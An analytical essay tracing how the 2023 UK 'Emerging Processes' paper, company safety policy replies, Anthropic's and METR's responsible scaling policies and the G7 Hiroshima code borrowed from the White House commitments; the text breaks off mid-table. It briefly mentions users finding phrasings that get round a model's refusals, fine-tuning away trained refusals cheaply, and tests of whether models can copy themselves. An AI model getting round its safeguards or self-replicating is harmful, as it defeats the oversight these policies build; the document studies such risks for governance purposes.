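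The area on misuse covers what happens once people are using a model. Red-teaming can show how a model might be misused, but not how people are actually using it. For example, a model may refuse to write fraudulent emails in testing, but a month after release someone may find a phrasing that gets round the refusal. Only a company that watches for patterns of abuse is likely to notice. The paper therefore suggests monitoring use, reviewing whether the safeguards still work and preparing for worst cases, including by being ready to withdraw a model quickly.

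That last suggestion is difficult for a company that publishes its model weights, because it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Officials acknowledged this, noting that developers of open models can take some measures, such as enforcing their licences, but that a company that offers a model only through its own servers can monitor its use, update it or withdraw it. This comparison was potentially more damaging to Meta than to the other six companies.

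The area on data inputs and audits concerns the period before training. Its purpose is to find and remove data that would give a model dangerous capabilities, and it suggests that companies also let outsiders examine the data. The White House list has no such item. The G7 included its own item on data in the Hiroshima code three days later.

### A question in place of a promise

In the White House text, companies state what they will do. The British paper gives them instructions such as "Conduct thorough risk assessments", but officials repeatedly softened these. They wrote that the government was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and that companies were best placed to decide what applied to them. They also warned that some measures might prove technically impossible or undesirable. Donelan called the publication "the start of the conversation".

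This changed what a company could be held to. A company that had promised to run a bug bounty would break its word if it didn't, but one that had only been asked about its practices could tell a minister it had no bug bounty without breaking any promise. In exchange, the government got more information. The July commitments required companies to publish very little about how they were keeping most of them, while the British request pressed each company to describe its practices, so readers could see where it had none.

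The request was also partly a way to check how companies were carrying out the July commitments. Officials wrote that the published policies would show how companies were "putting into practice voluntary AI safety commitments". That helps explain why so many of the replies read like progress reports to the US government.

Others soon treated the paper as more binding. Within days, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, described the paper's contents as 42 practices that companies "should be following". More than a year later, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) referred to voluntary commitments from the summits "in Bletchley and Seoul". OpenAI's wording has some basis, because companies at Bletchley did agree to support independent testing of their next models.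 But the nine areas contained no promises, and companies did not adopt the practices in the paper just by answering the letter.

### How the companies used the July wording

Meta (2023) relied most heavily on the White House commitments. Its reply repeats the same two sentences praising them under four different headings. It quotes commitments 2, 3 and 4, and one quotation has the British spelling "behaviours" where the original has "behaviors". On security, Meta closely follows the White House paragraph without quotation marks. It commits to treating unreleased weights as "core intellectual property" and limiting access to people "whose job function requires" it.

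However, Meta limited that undertaking to frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments". Unlike the British definition, that one excludes models that only match the most advanced ones of the day, so GPT-4 was a frontier model under the British definition but exempt from the model-specific promises in the White House commitments. The British government had asked about existing and future models, but Meta's promise probably covered no model then available.

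OpenAI described its progress "since making the voluntary commitments" and repeated their wording without marking it as a quotation. One sentence consists of "We are continuing to" followed by the whole White House heading on model weights. The company also listed the frontier risks for which outsiders had tested GPT-4: weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication. These are the first four items in the White House red-teaming list, in the same order, omitting only bias. OpenAI may have taken them from the White House list, which probably drew on OpenAI's earlier account of the same tests.

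Microsoft was more systematic. It observed that many of the nine areas related to the July commitments, and it began its sections by listing the relevant commitments, with its own additional promises in a different colour. It presented the exercise to the public as *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) on the same day as the British publication. It also asked readers to read OpenAI's reply alongside its own, because OpenAI developed the frontier models that Microsoft sold.

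Google DeepMind cited the commitment on outside reports by its number. It wanted more developers to make the commitments as their systems approached the frontier, and it saw the summit as a chance to win international support. Inflection, which had made the July commitments itself, quoted them on research into "the societal risks that AI systems can pose". That wording comes from the White House fact sheet. The authoritative full text has "societal risks posed by AI systems".

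OpenAI evidently revised its reply after publication. MIRI's review of 31 October quotes a sentence in which OpenAI calls its scaling policy a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", but the same sentence in AGORA's copy has "Preparedness Framework". Anyone comparing the wording of the replies therefore needs to know which version they have.

### Where the answers were thin

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues compared the first six replies with the 42 practices. Fifteen researchers took part, and at least two people checked each score. A company received two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing, for a maximum of 84 points.

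| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

The three companies in the middle are effectively tied, since one percentage point is less than one point out of 84. The gap between them and the bottom two is much larger. The reviewers found Amazon's reply short and less detailed than the others but praised its account of physical security at data centres.

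The weakest answers were mostly in the areas that the British had added. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data or the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse. Only Anthropic had published a policy on responsible capability scaling. Among the areas carried over from July, the reviewers singled out sharing information with governments, where no company did particularly well. Every company met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, but the reviewers suspected this was because the practice was too vague.

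These scores are a harsh test of the companies. The letter had asked about nine areas, but the reviewers marked the answers against 42 practices published later, so a company could lose points for omitting something nobody had asked about. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies volunteered than of what they did.

The companies' answers probably matched the questions least in the area of data. The reviewers thought Anthropic had read the question as being about its users' data rather than training data in general. Meta wrote mainly about privacy. OpenAI listed the material it filtered out, such as hate speech, adult content and spam, and Google DeepMind and Inflection described internal reviews to decide whether to use a dataset. None of these four described removing data because it might teach a model something dangerous, although the published paper gives that as the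 area's purpose. Either the September letter had not explained the purpose or the companies had little to report.

On misuse, Meta's entire answer was "See response above", which referred to its section on reporting vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind wrote much more, but some of it was not about misuse. In MIRI's review, Matthew Gray noted that the company described tracking the use of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to count the benefits to research. The passage did not address whether anyone was using it to design harmful proteins. OpenAI described looking for abuse after release and acting on what it found, but gave no figures. Inflection, which replied too late for the review, described round-the-clock monitoring and automatic alerts for suspicious behaviour.

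Gray and his colleague Nate Soares ranked the same six companies by how good they thought the policies were, rather than by how closely the policies matched the government's list. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and Amazon and Meta at the bottom. Some of their details need checking. In both available copies of its reply, Microsoft promises outside testing for dangerous capabilities "related to biosecurity and cybersecurity", but Gray wrote that the company never mentioned biological risks.

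Soares thought that none of the policies was close to adequate and that governments should have independent experts assess the risks instead of relying on companies' own accounts. Gray found little to evaluate unless a company rejected the premise of a question or gave an obviously bad answer. For example, he could not tell whether it mattered that one company offered at most $15,000 for a reported flaw and another at most $20,000.

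## Responsible capability scaling: from company policy to government paper

Responsible capability scaling was the only one of the nine British areas that was mainly about when a company should stop building or releasing a model. The White House commitments had no equivalent. The practices British officials listed under this heading later became paragraphs I to V of the Seoul commitments. The forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* says that in these commitments companies "commit to make responsible scaling policies".

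### Two texts from September 2023

Anthropic (2023) adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. A week later, METR (then called ARC Evals) published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general guide to such policies. METR had already tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself.

Anthropic credited METR with the idea, although the dates suggest that Anthropic had it first. Anthropic had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that METR and Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, were developing, and it thanked the team for "substantial advice". *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a reference page on the forum LessWrong, also credits METR with the proposal and Anthropic with a version of it. Years later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise said that METR introduced the proposal first.

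The British government was also involved early, though it is hard to tell how early. Anthropic's policy lists "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States as another influence, but names none. METR's guide cites a speech by Donelan as one of several recent discussions of responsible scaling, but METR edited the guide on 26 October, so she may have given the speech after the guide first appeared. The government probably had its own name for the idea, "responsible capability scaling", by 5 October, the date of Anthropic's letter. In the web version of that letter, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic says it is "heartened" that the government has advocated the approach.

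### How a scaling policy works

A company with such a policy tests its model for a dangerous capability and compares the result with a threshold it set in advance. If the model has reached the threshold, the company applies the safeguards it chose for that level, or pauses if it doesn't yet have them.

METR illustrated this with biological weapons. A company would test whether its model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work. If the model had strong capabilities of this kind, the company would need to ensure that nobody, including its own staff, could get the model to help with a weapon, and that nobody could steal the weights. If it couldn't prevent misuse, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and stop developing further models with such capabilities until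 its security improved.

Anthropic turned the idea into numbered AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 2 model might give out some information about weapons, but nothing much more useful than a search engine would provide. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk that somebody would deliberately cause a catastrophe, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

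Each level had two sets of safeguards. One set, mostly against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model of that level. The other, mostly against misuse, had to be ready before anyone used the model, inside or outside the company.

The tests had to measure the most a model could do, because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be able to explain how to build one. Anthropic therefore counted any ability that someone could bring out with extra training or tools for less than 1% of the original training cost. It reasoned that a thief could almost certainly remove the model's trained refusals for that amount.

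Anthropic also had to avoid training a model past a threshold between tests. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that a model would have needed if training methods had not improved, and every three months, in case better tools or fine-tuning had made an existing model more capable. The tests were meant to warn early, with a sixfold safety margin.

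Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. With a sixfold margin, tests should show warning signs from 10 units. If a model shows none at 9 units, a fourfold interval puts the next test at 36, after warning signs should have appeared but well before the model becomes dangerous. With an eightfold interval, the next test would come at 72 units, and Anthropic would already have trained a dangerous model. This arithmetic relies on capabilities growing fairly predictably with compute, which Anthropic acknowledged might not happen in the middle of training.

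After a warning, Anthropic could continue training only if the safeguards for the next level were already in place. Otherwise it would pause and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, the company would write a better one and update its policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

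### What the government changed

The Emerging Processes paper divides responsible capability scaling into seven practices. Most have a close match in the September texts.

| British practice | Closest match in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess risks before developing and deploying a model, and keep monitoring | Anthropic's regular tests, and its forecasts before each training run |
| 2. Set "risk thresholds" in advance | METR's "limits"; Anthropic's capability thresholds |
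| 3. Commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold, then assess the remaining risk | METR's "protections"; Anthropic's safeguards for each level |
| 4. Adapt safeguards to each stage of development and deployment | Anthropic's separate safeguards for training a model and for using it |
| 5. Prepare to pause | METR's "response"; Anthropic's promise to pause |
| 6. Share details with governments and other companies | Anthropic's promise to exchange reports of incidents with other developers |
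| 7. Set up internal accountability and outside verification | METR's "accountability"; Anthropic's board approval and Responsible Scaling Officer |

The British section on scaling cites neither METR nor Anthropic, but some of its vocabulary matches theirs. Anthropic worried about "overshooting" a threshold, so it created a "buffer" by intentionally designing its tests to "trigger at slightly lower capability levels". The UK Government put "overshooting" in quotation marks and suggested "intentionally lower buffer thresholds to trigger actions". METR asked how a developer would ensure that its commitments "are executed as intended", and the UK Government wanted outsiders to have more confidence that policies "are executed as intended".

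These phrases are short, and none would prove much alone, but finding them together in passages on the same subjects makes borrowing likely. Officials could have taken the words from the published texts or earlier drafts, or the researchers who advised them may already have used the same vocabulary.

The government replaced "responsible scaling policy", a type of document, with "responsible capability scaling", an activity. If it had asked companies for a scaling policy, those without one would have had to say so. But any company could answer a question about responsible capability scaling by describing how it developed its models responsibly, and several did.

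A larger change was to base the thresholds on risks instead of capabilities. Anthropic's thresholds depended on what a model could do if somebody removed its safeguards, whereas the British ones depended on the risk to everyone affected "given currently existing mitigations". Suppose two companies have equally capable models that could help somebody make a dangerous virus, but one company offers its model only through a closely monitored service and the other publishes the weights. Both models would cross a capability threshold, but perhaps only the published one would cross a risk threshold.

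Risk thresholds can cover more kinds of harm. The British examples were cyberattacks and fraud, and fraud can do serious damage while falling far short of Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. But risk thresholds are also harder to check, because a company has to estimate both what its model can do and how well its safeguards will work. Officials wanted companies to define thresholds with "specific, testable observations", so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. They added that such tests probably could not detect every risk reliably, and that companies might also need to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings.

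The change was incomplete. Officials still wanted companies to link risk thresholds to dangerous capabilities, and they used the phrase "capabilities thresholds" under the seventh practice. The phrase may be left over from an earlier draft or a source, though it also makes sense in context.

The British paper's clearest addition was that companies would notify governments. A company would tell the authorities when a model reached a risk threshold and which safeguards it proposed. It would notify them again before deployment, after applying the safeguards and reassessing the risk. Under its own policy, Anthropic sent test results to its board and to a trust that helps oversee the company, but it involved governments only in special cases, such as serious misuse. The British version would have let officials object before a release but not prevent it.

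The reassessment was also partly new. Officials wanted companies to check the "residual risk", meaning the risk left after safeguards are in place. Anthropic already had such a check for level 3, in which experts would try to get dangerous help from a model with its safeguards switched on. The British paper extended the idea to every threshold.

Officials suggested, only as an example of a possible standard, that a company might accept a remaining risk only if it was "as low as reasonably practicable". This phrase comes from British safety law and broadly means that whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost and trouble of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Anthropic's rule for level 3 was less flexible, because the company could not deploy a model if the experts got seriously dangerous help from it, however expensive the problem was to fix. Under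 the British test, a company could argue that reducing the risk further would cost too much. An inspector or a court can reject that argument when a factory makes it, but the British paper left the judgement to the company.

The wording on pauses became softer. Anthropic committed to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, whereas the British paper's heading is "Make preparations to pause". Officials suggested warning customers that they might lose access and planning how to limit the disruption. However, under the third practice a company would promise to proceed only if specific safeguards were in place, which amounts to a promise to stop if they are not. Donelan told the Commons on 9 November that she often called responsible capability scaling "a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). The comparison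 fits the tests better than the pause, because a smoke alarm detects danger but does not require anyone to act.

### What the companies answered

In its press release of 27 October, the UK Government described responsible capability scaling as a new framework that several firms were already putting into action. This somewhat overstated adoption, since only Anthropic, of the six companies in the Cambridge-led review, had published such a policy. The others had parts of one, plans for one, or neither.

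| Company | Scaling policy published by October 2023 | Position in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Safety levels and a commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | No | A policy in preparation, and joint reviews with Microsoft before deployment |
| Google DeepMind | No | Existing internal reviews, and a system of risk categories under study |
| Microsoft | No | Reliance on OpenAI's planned policy, and the same joint reviews |
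| Meta | No | An answer that opened with its experience of building AI responsibly |
| Amazon | No | A short reply overall, with no mention of risk management according to the reviewers |

In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI announced plans for a policy and promised tests of frontier models, "a spectrum of protective actions" and a structure for oversight. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether the policy would include thresholds set in advance, safeguards for each threshold or preparations to pause.

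OpenAI answered those questions in December. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the company would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after applying safeguards. It would deploy only models rated medium or below, and it would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. Rating a risk again after applying safeguards is much like the British residual risk assessment, but the step is so ordinary that OpenAI could easily have arrived at it independently.

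In October, OpenAI and Microsoft's closest equivalent to a scaling policy was their joint Deployment Safety Board. Any model above the capability thresholds the companies had agreed on needed the board's approval before either company deployed it. Microsoft dated the process to 2021, two years before the British request. But OpenAI acknowledged that the board decided only on deployment, not on whether to train a model. Crossing a threshold therefore required the board's approval but no particular safeguard, and no result obliged either company to pause training.

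Most of Google DeepMind's long answer described reviews it already carried out. An internal council of senior staff had been meeting for more than five years and could recommend whether a project should go ahead. The company was also exploring a system closer to Anthropic's. Before training, staff would place a model in a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models and adding a margin for error. During training, they would check whether the model was doing much better than expected. After training, they would apply the safeguards for its category, which only an expert committee could relax.

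This plan was stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. Safeguards would follow from a forecast and stay in place until somebody showed that the model didn't need them, whereas Anthropic would add safeguards after a test gave a warning. But it was only a plan, the company thought models at the time were unlikely to need it, and the answer contained no commitment to pause. Google DeepMind published a finished policy the following year. In a summary of their work, its researchers described the policy as broadly following "the approach of responsible capability scaling" (Google DeepMind, 2024).

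Meta and Amazon took longer. Meta released its first framework in February 2025, and its *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) links the framework to the promise it had made at Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all six companies among the twelve with published policies. It is not clear that the British question alone produced any of these documents, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already working on theirs when they replied, and Meta acted only after its promise at Seoul.

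### The dispute over the name

OpenAI objected to the word "scaling" and chose a different name for its own policy because a model can become much more capable "without significant increase in scale", for example through better algorithms. A policy that applied only to larger models would miss such an improvement.

Both September texts had already defined scaling broadly. Anthropic's definition, in a footnote, included improvements in algorithms, and METR's covered better tools, prompting and fine-tuning. OpenAI's complaint about the word was therefore fair, but it did not apply to the policies. The British addition of "capability" also removes the problem, whether or not officials added it for that reason. When Donelan opened the Bletchley summit on 1 November, she spoke of "responsible, risk-informed capability scaling", according to *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety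 Summit*. Her phrase combined the government's term with part of the name OpenAI was then using for its policy, "Risk-Informed Development Policy".

Nate Soares of MIRI had a more fundamental objection. "There is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now," he wrote in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a forum version of MIRI's review. In his view, any technical step towards AI smarter than humans carried an unacceptable risk. He also objected that under a scaling policy, a company continues by default until it finds a reason to stop. He would have preferred companies to stay where they were unless they really needed to go further, and to state in advance what would count as such a need.

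The default matters most when test results are unclear. If a company cannot tell whether its model would help somebody make a weapon, a policy that requires a pause only after a clear warning lets it continue, while Soares's rule requires it to stop.

Supporters replied that a scaling policy is a conditional pause. *RSPs are pauses done right*, posted under the name evhub on 14 October, called the central idea "evaluation-gated scaling", meaning that a company may scale only if its tests permit it. It argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy of their own, whereas scaling policies were concrete and a necessary first step. METR argued that people who disagreed about the danger could still support the same policy because, if the tests were accurate, development would stop where dangerous capabilities appeared and otherwise continue.

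This reply depends on the quality of the tests. METR admitted that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of finding tests that caught early warnings without constant false alarms. The government had similar doubts about testable thresholds. Soares would not have been satisfied even with better tests, because he thought the risk was already too high. Still, he thought it was good for companies to start naming conditions under which they would pause.

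The word "scaling" outlasted the argument. By 2026 even Meta used it in the title of its own policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

### Companies setting their own limits

A company that writes its own scaling policy decides how much risk other people must bear. Soares wanted independent risk assessments instead, and suggested panels of actuaries for them. Google DeepMind recognised part of the problem in its own reply. It called deciding when a model is safe enough to release a "normative decision" that somebody must take "in a legitimate way", but did not say who should take it.

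METR's main answer was that voluntary policies were a first step. Companies could adopt them quickly and find out which tests and safeguards worked, and regulators could then use that experience to write binding rules, probably with higher standards.

METR had been more enthusiastic at first. ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices*, a copy of the September text, calls such policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes. Some readers worried that METR was presenting them as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. METR revised its opening on 26 October, the day before the British paper came out. The new version largely accepts the objection, saying that voluntary commitments will probably be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" and that the policies are not meant to replace regulation.

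As a partial remedy, the British paper suggested that companies publish their thresholds and set them in consultation with outsiders, including governments, and that outsiders check whether companies followed their policies. But all of this was optional, and a company would still make the final decision.

The September texts also allowed for exceptions. Anthropic could change its policy with its board's approval, after consulting the trust. It could also loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments and in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. METR suggested a wider exception. A company could continue past its own limits if it thought rival developers posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way of stopping them, including pressing for regulation. It would have to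 tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

METR included this exception because careful companies might otherwise stop while careless ones went ahead. The reasoning is sensible, but it shows how little one company's limit can achieve if its competitors have none. Under this heading, Microsoft supported a different solution, a globally coordinated licensing system for highly capable models, in which regulators would oversee the risks and safeguards.

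## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 leaders' code follows the White House list. Each of the eight American commitments has a counterpart among the code's eleven actions, often with much of the commitment's explanatory text. Although the leaders issued the code three days after the British paper came out, it contains no risk thresholds, preparations to pause or anything else resembling responsible capability scaling. Work on an international code had begun before the White House commitments were published, however, and the earliest known paper from that work was European.

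### A two-page note in Luleå

In late May 2023, ministers from the United States and the European Union met in Luleå, Sweden, for the Trade and Technology Council, where the two sides try to align their policies. The council had worked on AI for about two years, mostly on terms and measurements that interested few outsiders. After ChatGPT arrived, its members wanted to show the public that they were acting on generative AI.

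In *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting* (Hendrix, 2023), Mark Scott of Politico, who covered the meeting, said the European Commission had written a two-page briefing note about a voluntary code of conduct. Margrethe Vestager handed it to Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, over lunch. Scott heard this from Vestager, so his account may overstate Europe's role in the plan. He doubted that the two sides could easily agree on anything "beyond platitudes".

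They planned to present the finished code to the G7 as a joint proposal, and companies would then sign up to it. According to the law firm Covington (2023), Vestager wanted standards on risk audits and transparency. Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023) reports that she also hoped to bring in countries outside the G7, such as India and Indonesia.

The Star reported that Vestager expected a draft within weeks and thought industry could commit to a final version "very, very soon". No such draft seems to have become public, and seven weeks later the White House announced its own commitments. The Commission's note does not appear to be public either, so outsiders cannot compare its wording with the code's. The two sides did share some wording, however. Scott noticed that the passage on researchers' access to platform data in the council's closing statement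 was "basically lifted word for word from the Digital Services Act", an EU law.

### From September to October

The digital ministers of the G7 (2023) published the first text on 7 September, 48 days after the White House commitments. It lists ten short principles as a basis for a code. Five begin with the opening words of a White House heading: "Publicly report", "Work toward", "Invest in", "Develop and deploy" and "Prioritize research". Some also match the wording that follows. In July companies had promised to report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and the ministers' third principle repeats the phrase with one comma fewer.

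The ministers also had a report that the OECD compiled that summer with input from the G7's working group. It listed disinformation, privacy and intellectual property among the members' main concerns. The ministers left data protection and intellectual property for later, and neither has its own principle in the September text.

By October the drafters had added an eleventh principle and put a short explanation under each. The European Commission opened a survey on this draft on 13 October. Its *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence* gave a deadline of 20 October, ten days before the leaders published the final text. American agencies, including the State Department, also asked for comments, according to Jones Day's *Draft Principles on Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* (2023). Japan's consultation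 ran from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles* (2023), and closed six days after the final text was published.

People who answered these surveys saw draft principles, not a draft of the code. The copy of the draft that Japan's Cabinet Office published for comment has no list of risks for red-teaming, and it contains almost nothing from the explanatory paragraphs of the White House list apart from some wording on watermarks. The longest parallels with the American text therefore became public only on 30 October, after the European survey had closed.

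The White House phrase "attempts to circumvent safeguards" became "attempts AI actors to circumvent safeguards" in the October draft. Somebody evidently inserted "AI actors" into the American wording and forgot the preposition. The error was corrected in the final code, which has "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards".

Between the draft and the code, the G7 weakened the passage that came closest to a ban. Under the October draft, organisations were not to develop or deploy systems that "violate human rights", "enable criminal misuse" or pose substantial risks to safety. Under the final text, they should not develop or deploy systems "in ways that" promote criminal misuse or pose such risks, and the text omits the clause about systems that violate human rights. The change from "enable" to "promote" matters for general chatbots, because a fraudster can misuse a chatbot even if its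 developer has never promoted fraud.

Changes that came from the surveys are harder to find. Davies proposed an additional principle on involving affected communities in the oversight of AI. The G7 kept to eleven, but added a sentence under action 9 that organisations should "work with civil society and community groups" to identify priority challenges. That is a much smaller role than oversight, and the addition may be unrelated to the proposal.

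### Where the eight commitments went

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has eleven actions, one for each of the eight White House commitments and three more.

| White House commitment | Hiroshima action | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 1. Identifying and mitigating risks | Testing becomes one part of managing risks throughout a system's life |
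| 2. Information sharing | 4. Information sharing and reporting of incidents | Incidents added |
| 3. Security of model weights | 6. Security controls | Extended to servers, datasets and physical security |
| 4. Reports by outsiders | 2. Vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment | Monitoring for misuse added |
| 5. Marking of AI-made audio and images | 7. Content authentication and provenance | No longer limited to audio and images |
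| 6. Public reporting | 3. Public reporting | Risks to human rights added |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 8. Research on societal, safety and security risks | Investment in mitigation added |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 9. The world's greatest challenges | Health and education replace cancer and cyber threats |
| None | 5. Governance and risk management policies | First published in September |
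| None | 10. International technical standards | First published in September |
| None | 11. Data inputs, personal data and intellectual property | First published in October |

The British had merged the commitments on information sharing and public reporting and had dropped the one on society's greatest challenges. The G7 kept all three as separate actions, so its drafters must have used the American list or something derived from it and cannot have relied on the British headings alone.

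The code is broader than the White House commitments in the models it covers. The companies' commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the existing frontier, which exempted GPT-4. The G7 dropped this limit and addressed developers of "the most advanced AI systems", which in October 2023 plainly included GPT-4. The code does not define the phrase. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the drafters wanted the flexibility to adapt to later systems.

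Under Action 1, organisations should also implement "appropriate mitigation to address identified risks and vulnerabilities", whereas the American list did not require companies to act on their test results.

The G7 made most of the text more tentative. Some form of "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualifies the eleven actions more than a dozen times, compared with twice in the July commitments. The American companies had said they would "ensure that they give significant attention" to a list of risks, while organisations under the code "devote attention" to them "as appropriate".

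### The two lists of risks

The White House had listed five areas for red-teaming. The G7 kept them in the same order, expanded all but one, and added two more.

| Subject | White House list, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" | Nuclear risks and "non-state actors" added |
| Cyberattacks | "Cyber capabilities" that "aid" the discovery of vulnerabilities | "Offensive cyber capabilities" that "enable" it |
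| Tools | "system interaction and tool use", including control of physical systems | Placed under risks to health and safety, with interference in "critical infrastructure" added |
| Copying | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "or training other models" added |
| Bias | "Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination" | Risks to individuals and communities, and breaches of privacy law, added |
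| Democracy | None | "disinformation or harming privacy" |
| Chain reactions | None | Effects on "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" |

The item on cyberattacks, which ends with the 27 shared words, changed least. The code keeps all but one of the item's 38 words and adds "Offensive" at the start. That word fits awkwardly with the concession about "useful defensive applications" later in the sentence.

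The G7 probably added nuclear risks by adopting a standard phrase. Defence and emergency officials usually speak of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the G7 replaced the shorter American list with those four terms in the same order. The addition happens to bring the code closer to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, which had also covered nuclear weapons. The words "including for non-state actors" make the concern about barriers to entry more specific, since a terrorist group would benefit more from lower barriers than a state that already has weapons laboratories.

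The addition to the item on copying is less clear. Developers already used the output of some models to train others, and nobody regarded this as a danger in itself. The drafters presumably meant a model that trains others without human instruction, but they did not say so. They kept the quotation marks around "self-replicating" from the American text.

The item on democracy probably came from the G7's surveys of its members, since the OECD's summer report had named both disinformation and privacy. The item on a chain reaction has no counterpart in the White House list, and its origin is unknown. Its phrase "an entire domain activity" isn't idiomatic English, but it looks like a literal translation of the French *domaine d'activité*, a field of activity. A French, Canadian or Commission official may have written it, although one odd phrase is weak evidence. The passage reappeared almost word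 for word in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, among risks that "international approaches" had identified.

The Hiroshima drafters may have worked from either the July or the September version of the American list. The code contains neither of the qualifications that the White House added in September. This is only weak evidence that they used the July version, because they could have replaced the qualifications with their own "as appropriate".

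### Promises in a guidance document

The leftover phrase "Organizations making these commitments" appears in action 1, shortly after the list of risks. In the same place, the White House text has "companies making this commitment commit to advancing ongoing research in AI safety".

The rest of the two sentences also matches. Both mention research on interpretability, meaning how a system reaches its decisions, and both end with research on increasing robustness against misuse. The G7 version has "robustness and trustworthiness of advanced AI systems against misuse". "Trustworthiness against misuse" makes little sense, so somebody probably added "trustworthiness", which G7 texts use often, to the American sentence.

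The word "commitments" could also come from an earlier G7 draft written as promises, and there are signs that one existed. The eleven actions say that organisations "commit" or have "a commitment" in five other places. At least two of these, on working with others on systemic risks and on having a process for managing vulnerabilities, have no counterpart in the White House text. If the wording came only from pasted White House sentences, it should not appear in those two places.

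Action 8 makes the same point twice. Its first paragraph, which is nearly identical to the October draft, says that the action includes "conducting, collaborating on and investing in research". The next begins "Organizations commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" and repeats most of the first. The most likely explanation is that someone merged two drafts, one based on the October principles and the other on promises, and did not remove the overlap.

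The paragraph that reads like a promise is also the closer of the two to the White House text. It includes protecting children, as the White House commitment on research does, and managing the risks of AI "so that their benefits can be realized", where the White House has "its benefits". So there was probably an earlier draft written as promises, by someone who had the White House text. Such a draft would fit Vestager's plan, announced in Luleå, for companies to sign the code.

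The other long parallels fit this explanation. They include a 13-word phrase on limitations that affect "the domains of appropriate use", and parts of the clauses on model weights and bug bounties. None is in the October draft. But the drafters could have been working on the code privately alongside the principles, so the American wording may be older than its first publication in October suggests.

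### The three new actions and the British headings

Actions 5 and 10, on governance policies and technical standards, were in the ministers' text of 7 September. The Trade and Technology Council had been working on both subjects. It had published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management in 2022, and at Luleå it set up expert groups, including one on standards. The council is therefore a plausible source of the two topics, though no distinctive phrase connects its work with either action.

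The actions on risk management and standards both changed over the autumn. In September, developers were to "develop and disclose" their plans for managing risk, and by October they were also to implement them. The action on standards became weaker, as "alignment with" international standards changed to "adoption" of them "where appropriate". In October the drafters included "where appropriate" twice in one heading, but they removed the duplicate before publication.

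Action 11 concerns data, on which the ministers had no principle in September. The October draft has one headed "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits", which nearly matches the heading of the ninth British area, "Data input controls and audits". People who write about AI usually call this material "training data", so two groups of drafters are unlikely to have chosen the phrase in both headings independently.

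The British heading is probably older than the G7's. Anthropic used it, with "audit" in the singular, in answers it dates to 5 October, eight days before the G7 draft became public. Even if the company relabelled some answers later, the singular suggests that this heading came from the original request. Covington's (2023) summary of the G7 draft also has "audit", but the copy circulated in Japan has "audits", so the law firm may have dropped the "s" by mistake.

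Two other changes to the G7 draft that autumn brought it closer to the British request. The replies from Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share headings that probably came from Donelan's September letter.

| Heading in the company replies | G7 principles, 7 September | G7 draft, 13 October |
|---|---|---|
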